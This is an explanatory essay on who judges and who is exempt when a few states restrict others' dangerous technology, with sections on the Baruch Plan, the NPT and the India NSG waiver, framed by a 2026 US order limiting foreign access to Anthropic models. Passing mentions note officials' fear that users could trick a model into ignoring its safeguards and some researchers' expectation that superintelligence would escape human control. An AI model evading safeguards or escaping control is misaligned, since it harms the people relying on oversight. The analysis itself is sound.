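# When a few states restrict others' dangerous technology in advance: who judges the threat and who is exempt

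## What it means to restrict others in advance, and the five questions to ask

On 12 June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence (AI) company, to bar all foreign nationals, but not Americans, from its two newest AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials feared that users could trick Fable 5 into ignoring its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the officials gave only verbal evidence, and the company knew of no resulting harm.

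Governments have tried to restrict dangerous technology in advance since the first atomic bombs. This means that a state, or a few states together, stops others from acquiring or using a technology before anyone has misused it. Outsiders can examine the traces of a harm that has already happened, but a harm that has not happened exists only as a forecast. The person or body that makes the forecast and decides which actors count as a potential threat is the judge. The judge often belongs to the restricting group, the states or companies that impose the restriction. The group often keeps using the technology itself, and this freedom to do what others may not is the exemption. There can be good reasons for it, since the group may be more careful than other actors or may need the technology for defence. But the group also benefits from the exemption, so it has a stake in the forecast.

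### Pre-emptive and preventive action

In international law, pre-emptive action responds to an attack that is about to happen, while preventive action responds to a danger that may arise later. According to the Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, a state that strikes first has to show that the attack it faced was real and imminent, and others can hold it to account, at least politically, if later events show otherwise. In ordinary speech, "pre-emptive" covers anything done in advance, and governments have taken advantage of this loose usage. In its 2002 National Security Strategy, the Bush administration promised to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of an enemy's attack remained uncertain, which international law would class as preventive action. Most proposals to restrict AI are also preventive in this strict sense.

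The usual test for imminence comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the American steamer *Caroline*. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Canada, the steamer was carrying men and arms to rebels on an island in the Niagara River. The US government had tried to keep its citizens out of the rebellion and had largely failed. A British force crossed into New York, burned the boat and sent it over Niagara Falls, and two people died. Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, answered in 1841 that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that its forces had done nothing unreasonable or excessive.

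Lawyers now commonly treat Webster's sentence as the general rule for self-defence. The law professor Kearley, in *Raising the Caroline*, thinks this is a misreading. He found that until the United Nations era, writers applied the sentence only to cases like the original, where a state uses force in peacetime inside another state that cannot or will not stop hostile activity there. If the sentence covered all self-defence, a country would have to prove overwhelming necessity before repelling an invasion of its own empty territory.

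Kearley's narrow version fits AI surprisingly well. The threat to Canada came from private persons whose government had failed to stop them, and a company that trains a risky model under a lax government is in a similar position. Even so, hardly any AI project would meet Webster's standard, because states would have plenty of time to deliberate about a data centre that might produce something dangerous in two years.

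### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. Under Article 51, a state keeps its "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Under Chapter VII, the Council itself may authorise force.

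Read literally, Article 51 leaves no room for striking first. Kearley reports that many commentators take the word "inherent" to preserve the older customary right, including Webster's test. A panel of sixteen that the UN secretary-general appointed after the invasion of Iraq took roughly this view in *A more secure world* (2004). The panel held that a threatened state may act alone if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. The broadcaster RFE/RL (2004) reported that the panel wanted states to obtain the Council's consent before acting against threats that are not imminent. On the panel's reading, then, a state may judge an imminent threat for itself and answer for that judgement afterwards, but the Council judges more distant threats.

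The UN Security Council has wide power here. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it determines whether a "threat to the peace" exists, and the Charter neither defines such a threat nor requires it to be imminent. After finding a threat, the Council can order economic and diplomatic measures under Article 41, or military measures under Article 42 if it considers those inadequate. Members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out its decisions.

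The exemption comes from the voting rule. A decision under Chapter VII needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council tries to settle it peacefully under Chapter VI. No such duty applies under Chapter VII, so a permanent member whose own conduct threatens the peace can vote on its own case and defeat any measure against itself. In practice, the Council therefore cannot enforce anything against the five, although Article 2(4) binds them like everyone else and Article 2(1) founds the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are, both hold a veto.

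### From refusing to sell to armed attack

Most restrictions stop far short of force. The mildest is a company's or government's refusal to sell. An export control legally requires sellers to get government permission before transferring goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or persons. A government can also bar people from a service that runs on computers within its reach. This is newer, and Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, described the June order as the first export-control measure to target specific AI models. Interdiction goes further and stops a shipment in transit between other parties. Sabotage damages the target's equipment or software, usually in secret, and armed attack is the last resort.

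The important change comes at interdiction. Milder measures withhold things that the restricting group or its own companies supply, whereas interdiction and harsher measures interfere with other people's property and generally need a legal justification that a refusal to trade does not. The UN Charter makes nearly the same division, with interrupted trade and communications under Article 41 and blockade and military operations under Article 42. The milder measures are also easier to undo. Washington lifted the June controls after eighteen days, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts, but a government cannot reverse the bombing of a laboratory.

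A measure that is mild in form can still do great harm. When a technology has only one supplier, a refusal to sell may set a country back by years, and it doesn't require a vote at the United Nations.

### Three sources of legitimacy

A group may be able to enforce a restriction and still lack legitimacy, the right to make rules for others. Legitimacy can come from consent and participation, fair procedure, or good results, and a restriction may do well on one of these and poorly on another.

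The Security Council's authority is based on consent. Under Article 24, it acts on behalf of UN members, who accepted its powers when they joined. This consent is fairly limited, since states that joined after 1945 had to accept the five existing permanent seats, and a member without a seat on the Council can join a discussion that specially affects its interests but cannot vote. States that have not joined an agreement, called non-parties, have not consented to it at all, yet Article 2(6) requires the UN to ensure that even non-members follow its principles as far as peace requires.

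How many states need to take part? In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Klein and Patrick (2024) favour universal bodies for some tasks. They accept that other tasks may be feasible only in narrow coalitions, whose members share values, possess the relevant AI capabilities or can move faster. That is the best practical case for a small restricting group. The drawback, they note, is that states unhappy with existing institutions may set up rival ones.

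Fair procedure means rules known beforehand, evidence that the accused can answer, and some form of appeal. The 2004 panel criticised the Council because people and organisations on its terrorism sanctions list had no way to have their listing reviewed. Anthropic's complaint about the June order was also about procedure. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but that does not affect whether the principle is right.

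Another question is whether the restriction would produce good results. If a technology could kill millions, a rule that nobody may act until every state agrees gives the most reckless state a veto over everyone's safety. The 2004 panel gave results a large place in its criteria for authorising force, which included whether action would probably succeed and whether its consequences were likely to be worse than those of doing nothing. But before anyone acts, the results can only be forecast, and the judge who found the threat also makes that forecast. Even when a restriction succeeds, outsiders can't tell the danger it prevented from one that never existed.

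### Why AI raises the question

A current AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers called weights. A company produces the file by training, which means repeatedly adjusting those numbers as specialised chips process huge amounts of data. The computing power used to train or run a model is called compute, and engineers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time.

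Restriction in advance is feasible only because of compute. Training frontier AI takes many thousands of advanced chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Klein and Patrick observed in 2024 that the development of such chips and of advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of countries. Those countries can withhold the chips from everyone else.

The finished model is much harder to control. Its weights can be copied like any other file, and running it takes far less hardware than training it. Once a developer has published the weights, or a thief has taken them, no government can recall them. The core argument for acting early is that control is possible while chips are scarce and few parties have the weights, but may not be possible later.

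The rest of the argument depends on what the models can do. In June 2026 Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Barnett and Scher worry about biological weapons, which they think are much easier to build than to defend against. But a programmer must find a software flaw before repairing it, so a model that helps attackers will usually help defenders too, and a country cut off from the model loses its help with defence as well as attack.

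Some people also fear superintelligence itself, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (The US government has used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general since September 2026.) Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence, if it comes soon, to escape human control by default. Exempting a careful few makes sense when the danger is misuse by outsiders, but if these researchers are right, the exempt group could cause a catastrophe as easily as anyone else.

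Their comparison of four possible futures shows the difference. In a "US National Project", one government races ahead and takes control of AI development worldwide. They rate the risk of misuse in this future as low, but the risks of loss of control, war and lasting bad rule as high. For an internationally agreed halt, they rate the risks of misuse, loss of control and war as low and the risk of lasting bad rule as moderate. They list "international legitimacy" as an advantage of the halt and breaking international norms as a drawback of the national project. These ratings are their own judgement, and they campaign for the halt. The other two futures are the present light regulation, which leaves most decisions to companies, and a standoff in which rival states threaten to sabotage each other's projects and each judges the others.

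### The five questions

The arrangements for restricting atomic energy, computer chips and AI models can be compared by asking the same five questions about each, even though the technologies have little in common.

1. Who judges? It may be one government, a coalition, an international body or a company. A rule is self-judging if the state that invokes it decides for itself whether its conditions are met.

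2. On what evidence and standard? Webster asked for an overwhelming and immediate necessity. At the other extreme a judge may act on what an actor could do one day, or on nothing more than its nationality. It also matters whether anyone outside the restricting group gets to see the evidence.

3. Who is exempt? Sometimes the text names the exempt parties. Sometimes, as with the veto, the exemption follows from a voting rule and appears nowhere as such. Some exemptions come with a promise to give the technology up later.

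4. What do the restricted receive in return? They might get access to peaceful uses, protection or a share of the profits, or they might get nothing. Klein and Patrick note that policy discussions in the Global South have tended to dwell on what AI could do for development, while many policymakers in richer countries have stressed its risks, so the states asked to go without may be those that most want the benefits.

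5. Who can review or end the restriction? A court, a vote or an expiry date can each do it. Without one of these, a restriction lasts as long as the restricting group likes. The Security Council's voting rule has this effect too: a permanent member can block the lifting of an open-ended measure as easily as it could have blocked the measure in the first place.

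## The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up if every country handed the dangerous parts of its atomic industry to an international body. The UN General Assembly had set up an Atomic Energy Commission that January and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons, with safeguards to protect states that complied from those that cheated. Washington had to decide what those safeguards should be.

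### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee on international control of atomic energy. It passed the work to five consultants: their chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three business executives. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously concluded that outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check compliance would fail.

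Atomic power and atomic bombs need mostly the same mines, plants and reactors, so an inspector who found a reactor would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the plutonium. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single uranium-separation plant. These inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments and know as much as the engineers they were watching, and few good scientists would want to spend their careers looking for bad faith. Each government would also suspect its neighbours of cheating and so have a reason to cheat as well.

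The consultants therefore proposed that states should lose the right to do any dangerous work. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. A state that opened its own uranium mine would break the rules, whatever it wanted the uranium for. This solves much of the problem of judging a threat in advance, because the judge no longer has to forecast anyone's intentions. If the Authority suspected a hidden site, it might have to convince the International Court before it could demand access.

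The scheme was feasible in theory because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits are rare. The consultants admitted that control would be much harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

In return, states could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors and build power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which was mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought that about half of all atomic power could be open to national and private operators. But Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for people who work on AI governance, call denaturing a speculative fix that history has not borne out.

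The Authority would also spread its plants around the world. It could not stop a country from seizing the plants on its soil, but other countries could then seize the plants on theirs and so would not fall behind.

During the transition, however, the United States would be exempt and would keep its plants and its bombs. The consultants expected negotiators to write the timetable into the Authority's charter. But Acheson's committee wrote in its covering letter that although the plan would require the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, the American government had to decide when.

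### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he rewrote parts of it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he left mining and refining to private industry but kept the most dangerous activities under the Authority's ownership or management.

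Baruch's main addition was punishment. In his speech to the Commission on 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. The treaty would fix penalties in advance for illegally holding a bomb or bomb material, seizing one of the Authority's plants, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without a licence. Zaidi and Dafoe count atomic attack among the possible punishments, but Baruch did not mention it in the speech. He left the severity of the penalties to the nations and offered no appeal.

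Baruch also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto a punishment. He argued that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an existing plant might need twelve months or less, which left little time for debate.

The plan would have come into force roughly in this order:

1. The United States tells the Commission enough for its members to understand the proposals.
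2. States ratify a charter that creates the Authority and sets out the stages.
3. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium, with free access for its staff, and brings these materials under its control.
4. States hand over dangerous activities stage by stage, and the Authority distributes plants and stockpiles among them.
5. Once control works and the penalties are in place, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and gives the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

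Baruch did not specify who would certify that control was working.

Baruch's plan would have removed, on atomic matters, the veto that shields the five permanent members of the Security Council from enforcement. Binding all five equally looks fairer than the Charter, but it would still have favored a power that could count on a majority. The Soviet Union expected to lose the votes because the United States and its allies dominated the Council and, in Soviet eyes, the General Assembly even more. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought any controlling body would in practice be American.

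Some Americans thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war, without asking the Council. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann made similar criticisms. They were probably right about great powers, since a Council vote would hardly have stopped one. But a permanent member could have used its veto to protect a small client state, and Baruch's change might have mattered in such a case.

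### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order, putting disarmament before controls. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that month (National Library of New Zealand), states would agree to outlaw the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Within six months, each would pass laws with severe penalties for violations. Two committees under the Security Council would organise the exchange of information and oversee the agreement, and the Council's permanent members would keep their veto.

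The Soviet proposal appeared to let every government police itself, but Gromyko rejected that reading. In Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report of 31 July, he explained that the Security Council could impose sanctions, and he added that no inspection could guarantee peace. But the veto would still have shielded the Soviet Union and the United States, the two countries that mattered most, from sanctions. In Papers Past's *Soviet’s Proposal*, the Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, made the simpler objection that governments had outlawed weapons before and the bans had failed.

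At the end of December, ten members of the Commission voted for the American approach, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments saw the abstentions as an effective veto. The Commission could only send proposals to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that Baruch wanted to remove.

Neither side paused its weapons work during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Commission dissolved in 1952.

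### Why neither side could safely go first

Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone had looked for a secret Soviet programme. American planners also relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army, which after demobilisation was far larger than the Western forces in Europe. If the ban had then failed, the United States would have lost its main means of defending its allies.

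That danger was real but limited. The United States would have kept its engineers and probably much of its production equipment and facilities, so it could have rebuilt its arsenal faster than a rival could build one from nothing. The arsenal was also much smaller than most officials believed. Zaidi and Dafoe report that one military plan from January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven.

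Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey at the start. Wallace compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. It would have had to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey having given up very little. The survey would also have shown American bombers where to strike. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the process.

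I think the Soviet objection to the sequence was stronger than the American one. If the plan failed, the United States could rebuild its bombs, but the Soviet Union could not take back what its rivals had learned about the location of its mines.

But a better sequence would probably not have produced a treaty. After August 1945 Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and he opposed any foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Historians generally regard Gromyko's plan as propaganda, and by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating for propaganda too.

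Changing the order of the steps would not have solved the more basic problem of inspection. Inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme could have satisfied both governments.

### The case for coercion

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. In *If Russia Strikes* (1949), the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities. Several American generals also favoured force.

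Even Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher known for his pacifism, called on the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. They also quote a member of the audience at one of his speeches, who remembered him saying that America had to attack first. In this account, Russell argued that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that history showed the two superpowers would then fight sooner or later, and that their war would be far worse than either world war. Recommending an attack is different from recommending a threat, which is made in the hope that nobody will have to carry it out. A listener's memory is weak evidence that Russell recommended the attack itself.

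Both versions rely on a forecast that war was inevitable, but the two superpowers never fought an atomic war. That doesn't prove the forecast was unreasonable, since they may have been lucky. The practical objections are harder to answer. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many of its targets were. An attack would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army might have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe estimate that millions of Soviets would have died, though they call their casualty figures crude.

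An ultimatum would also have removed much of what made the Baruch Plan attractive. The UN Charter forbids threats of force, and a government that signs under threat of atomic attack has not consented in any useful sense. The United States alone would have judged the danger and would have kept its bombs while enforcing that judgement.

### What carries over to AI

Zaidi and Dafoe take some encouragement from how far the plan got. The United States seriously considered giving up its monopoly on atomic weapons, and even sceptics supported international control for a while, but much of that support disappeared once it required real compromise. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that clearer policymaking would probably not have saved the negotiations, and that one historical episode cannot show what usually happens.

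*Cold War to Code War*, an analysis by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty and describes the loss of power in arms control as largely symbolic. That understates the Soviet objection, which concerned the location of mines and factories that American bombers could hit. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blog post about superintelligent AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly, and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began more modest controls in 1957.

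The comparison with AI fails first on ownership. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, but businesses already use them for ordinary work. An authority therefore could not treat every data centre as a danger signal, as Lilienthal's consultants wanted to treat every unauthorised mine. It would have to find out what the chips were being used for, which brings back the inspection problem the consultants had tried to avoid. Modern proposals for a ban on superintelligence face the same difficulty. Controlling chips would also fail to cover any model whose weights were already public.

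Spreading facilities among countries would also give less protection with AI than with nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can reliably retaliate after an attack, but there is no obvious point at which a larger lead in AI stops mattering. A country that seized an AI facility a few months before its rivals did might gain an advantage they could not make up.

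The consultants wanted their Authority to lead the world in atomic research, because otherwise it would not recognise new dangers. An AI authority built on that principle would have to develop the most capable systems itself. Zaidi and Dafoe expect accidents with AI to be harder to manage than accidents with bombs or reactors, because AI systems adapt. If they are right, giving the dangerous work to an international authority could end the rivalry between states but still leave the risk of losing control of the systems.

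Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain would have been easier to find if the superpowers had been roughly equal. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so every possible sequence of steps favoured one side. The prospects for a bargain on AI may be better in this respect, because the United States and China both have leading AI companies and each could give up something comparable at the same time.

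## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the suppliers' exception for India

In the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), nearly every country has promised not to build atomic bombs. It opened for signature in July 1968, entered into force in 1970, and now has 191 parties. Baruch had asked the only country with the bomb to give it up, but by 1968 five countries had one. The treaty left those five arsenals alone, at least for the time being, and was meant to prevent a sixth.

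### A date in place of a judge

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (online text from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, UNODA). Only the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China had done so.

The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Applying this rule doesn't require predicting how a country will behave. The drafters did not need to argue that France was safer with the bomb than Sweden, and a test explosion is hard to hide or dispute. But the cutoff date is unrelated to how a country behaves. American officials had discussed bombing China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, yet the treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state.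 India first tested a device in 1974, so however responsibly it acts, it can join only as a non-nuclear state, which would mean giving up its weapons.

| | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Keep them, but may not hand them over or help others get them (Article I) | May not make them, receive them or seek help in making them (Article II) |
| Inspection | None required | International inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful use (Article III) |
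| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to it, and a duty to help others (Article IV) | The same |
| Disarmament | Negotiate in good faith (Article VI) | The same |
| Amendments | Each of the five can block one (Article VIII) | Only those on the inspection agency's board can block one alone |
| Leaving | Three months' notice, with reasons (Article X) | The same |

The deadlines are unequal too. A country that joins today as a non-nuclear state must open talks on inspection by the day it joins, and the inspection agreement must be in force within eighteen months. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament. It requires only that all parties, including those without nuclear weapons, pursue negotiations.

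### What the other states received

The treaty's most concrete offer to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons was technology. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires parties that can help others develop it to do so, with special regard for developing countries. This right is in tension with the ban on weapons because civilian and military plants overlap, a problem that had troubled Lilienthal's consultants. Article V also offered non-nuclear states low-cost access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours. That idea was abandoned, so the offer had no practical value.

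The treaty's supporters usually put more weight on security. A small country's most likely enemy is a neighbour rather than a superpower. If one of two rivals builds a bomb, the other will probably follow, and both end up poorer and in more danger. Each would gladly promise not to build one if it could check that the other was keeping the same promise, and inspections make that possible. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that an arms race among minor powers would probably leave them less safe. They add that the great powers protected states that complied and threatened states that did not.

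This is a good reason for small states to restrain themselves and each other, but a weaker one for exempting five large states. Latin American governments had already agreed in 1967 on a regional ban that exempted none of them, and Article VII of the NPT allows such treaties. The case for the exemption was practical, since the five would not have signed without it.

The security argument hardly applied to India. Its most powerful rival was China, which had beaten it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. The treaty would have barred India from having nuclear weapons while letting China keep its own.

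### Who judges compliance

The cut-off date settles which states are exempt, but someone still has to judge whether the other parties comply once they have joined. Each non-nuclear party declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors use accounts, seals and cameras to check that none of it has gone missing. These checks are called safeguards. A state that also accepts an Additional Protocol gives the inspectors more information and access to more places.

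The inspectors report to the Agency's director general, but its 35-country Board of Governors decides by vote whether a country has committed a violation. The Board can then refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) detected uranium traces at sites that Iran had not declared. In June 2025, after a long investigation with little Iranian cooperation, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and in September 2026 it referred the case to the UN Security Council. Hindustan Times' *UN nuclear watchdog board 'reports' Iran to the UN Security Council* gives the vote as 23 in favour, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstaining. One member was behind with its dues and did not vote.

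Iran's failure to explain the traces and to let inspectors account for its material was enough for the Board, which did not need to find that Iran was building a bomb. Such an audit is much easier to carry out fairly than a forecast of intentions, though it puts the burden of proof on the country under inspection. A failed audit also doesn't establish whether the country is building a bomb. The director general, Rafael Grossi, has warned that Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% could be enough for ten bombs, but he said in the same interview that this did not mean Iran had one.

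The exempt states play a large part in judging the others. In practice all five hold seats on the Board, because the Agency's statute favours countries with advanced nuclear industries, and they vote on inspections that the treaty does not impose on them. The United States, Britain and France sponsored the September resolution with Germany. But according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote*, China and Russia joined Iran in arguing that the Agency had no legal basis for reporting on it. China or Russia can veto Security Council sanctions, so the referral will probably lead to none.

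However, a verdict can have consequences outside the Council. Israel began bombing Iran a day after the Board's finding in June 2025, and Iran's envoy has called this proof of the sponsors' hidden agenda. The timing alone does not prove a hidden agenda, but it gives other governments a reason to worry about what may follow when inspectors report a problem.

### The charge of discrimination

India refused to sign the treaty in 1968 and has called it discriminatory ever since. After India tested five more devices in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, set out its case in *Foreign Affairs* under the title "Against Nuclear Apartheid". His central question was why nuclear deterrence should be sensible policy for Western countries but dangerous for India to practise. India's official position has been that all countries should disarm. Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External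 Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, repeated the call for "universal, non-discriminatory and total elimination" and traced it to a plan that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi took to the UN in 1988. A country with a growing arsenal can easily hold this position because nobody expects the others to accept it, but that criticism does not answer Jaswant Singh's question.

The non-nuclear states once had a way to press for disarmament. Article X called for a conference after twenty-five years, where a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. Non-nuclear states held nearly all the votes, so they could have extended it ten years at a time and tied each renewal to progress on disarmament. On 11 May 1995, the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, alongside promises of stricter reviews and a list of disarmament principles.

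Giving up the treaty's expiry date was a bargaining mistake, because the date was the best leverage the restricted states had. The decision is easier to defend as security policy, because a cautious government will keep the means to build a bomb if the ban might lapse in ten years.

A year later the International Court of Justice gave the restricted states some support. In a non-binding advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly, the judges held unanimously that states must pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith and conclude them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued the nuclear-armed states for failing in this duty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan reached a ruling, and in 2016 the Court dismissed all three because it found no legal dispute between the parties at the time of filing.

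In 2017, 122 governments adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons with no exemption for any country. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as recent agreements that major powers have not joined.

### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet every five years to review the treaty. The conference that ended in New York on 22 May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had.

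The review conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts of an outcome document. United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first with the last. The first draft criticised the growth of arsenals and supported a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. It contained the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons indefinitely. It also called for human control over nuclear weapons and a successor to New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian warheads that had expired in February. Viet had removed or weakened all of this by the fourth draft, so the restricted states would have gained little even if the conference had adopted it.

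The conference failed over a single paragraph about Iran. The paragraph, still in brackets to mark disagreement, included a line that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegate said that his government had been ready to accept the text and that Iran had held the other members hostage. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), from a Washington group that campaigns for arms control, attributes the failure to references to Iran that the United States insisted on including. Both accounts can be true, since a text that needs everyone's agreement fails whenever two parties refuse to give way. The United States then tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process, but according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks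 even further away* (2026), Russia, China and Iran blocked this.

The treaty remains in force, and the next review is due in 2031. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect others to meet their obligations if they neglected their own. No review conference can punish the five for neglecting their obligations, and each of them can block any change to the treaty.

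The restricted states can leave the treaty, though. Under Article X, a party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. It has to state those events to the other parties and the Security Council, but it alone judges whether they justify leaving. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Iranian legislators have invoked the same clause since the American and Israeli attacks on their country. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes one of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, complaining that the treaty "has brought us no benefit". In November 2026 the chairman of the parliament's security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready but that Iran's leadership had to decide, according to the Bulgarian news report *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (Vesti.bg, 2026).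 Rezaei's complaint leaves out Iran's own conduct towards the inspectors, but he does have a point about the treaty's text. No article protects a party's inspected nuclear sites from attack, and only the preamble recalls the UN Charter's ban on force.

### A club of exporters makes an exception

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear equipment responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 45 members by 2008. The Group is not based on a treaty. Its members agree on guidelines by consensus, and each applies them through its own export controls. Countries that only buy have no vote, so the exporters in effect set the terms of nuclear trade for everybody.

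In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made "comprehensive" safeguards a condition of sale. A buyer outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states had to open all its nuclear activities to IAEA inspection, not just the plant it was buying. India could not accept this without exposing its weapons programme, so it had trouble buying even uranium.

The Bush administration wanted closer relations with India and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to lift the condition. A first meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. At the next one, on 6 September, the members adopted a revised American draft by consensus, as the Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records. The IAEA had no say in the decision and only circulated the text to its members for information.

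That text, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), begins with steps India had taken "voluntarily". India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and place the civilian plants under safeguards. It would refrain from selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, follow the Group's guidelines in its own exports, and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, members could sell it nuclear equipment and materials for use in the safeguarded plants, and would tell one another about the most sensitive of these sales. The Group's chairman would also consult India about changes to the guidelines, which gave India a chance to comment that other non-members did not have.

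Under the waiver's limited review provision, members meet and consult if any of them thinks circumstances call for it. The text mentions India's moratorium on nuclear testing but does not specify what would happen if India tested again. Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) reported this omission the next day. Since the Group works by consensus, a single government friendly to India could block the waiver's withdrawal.

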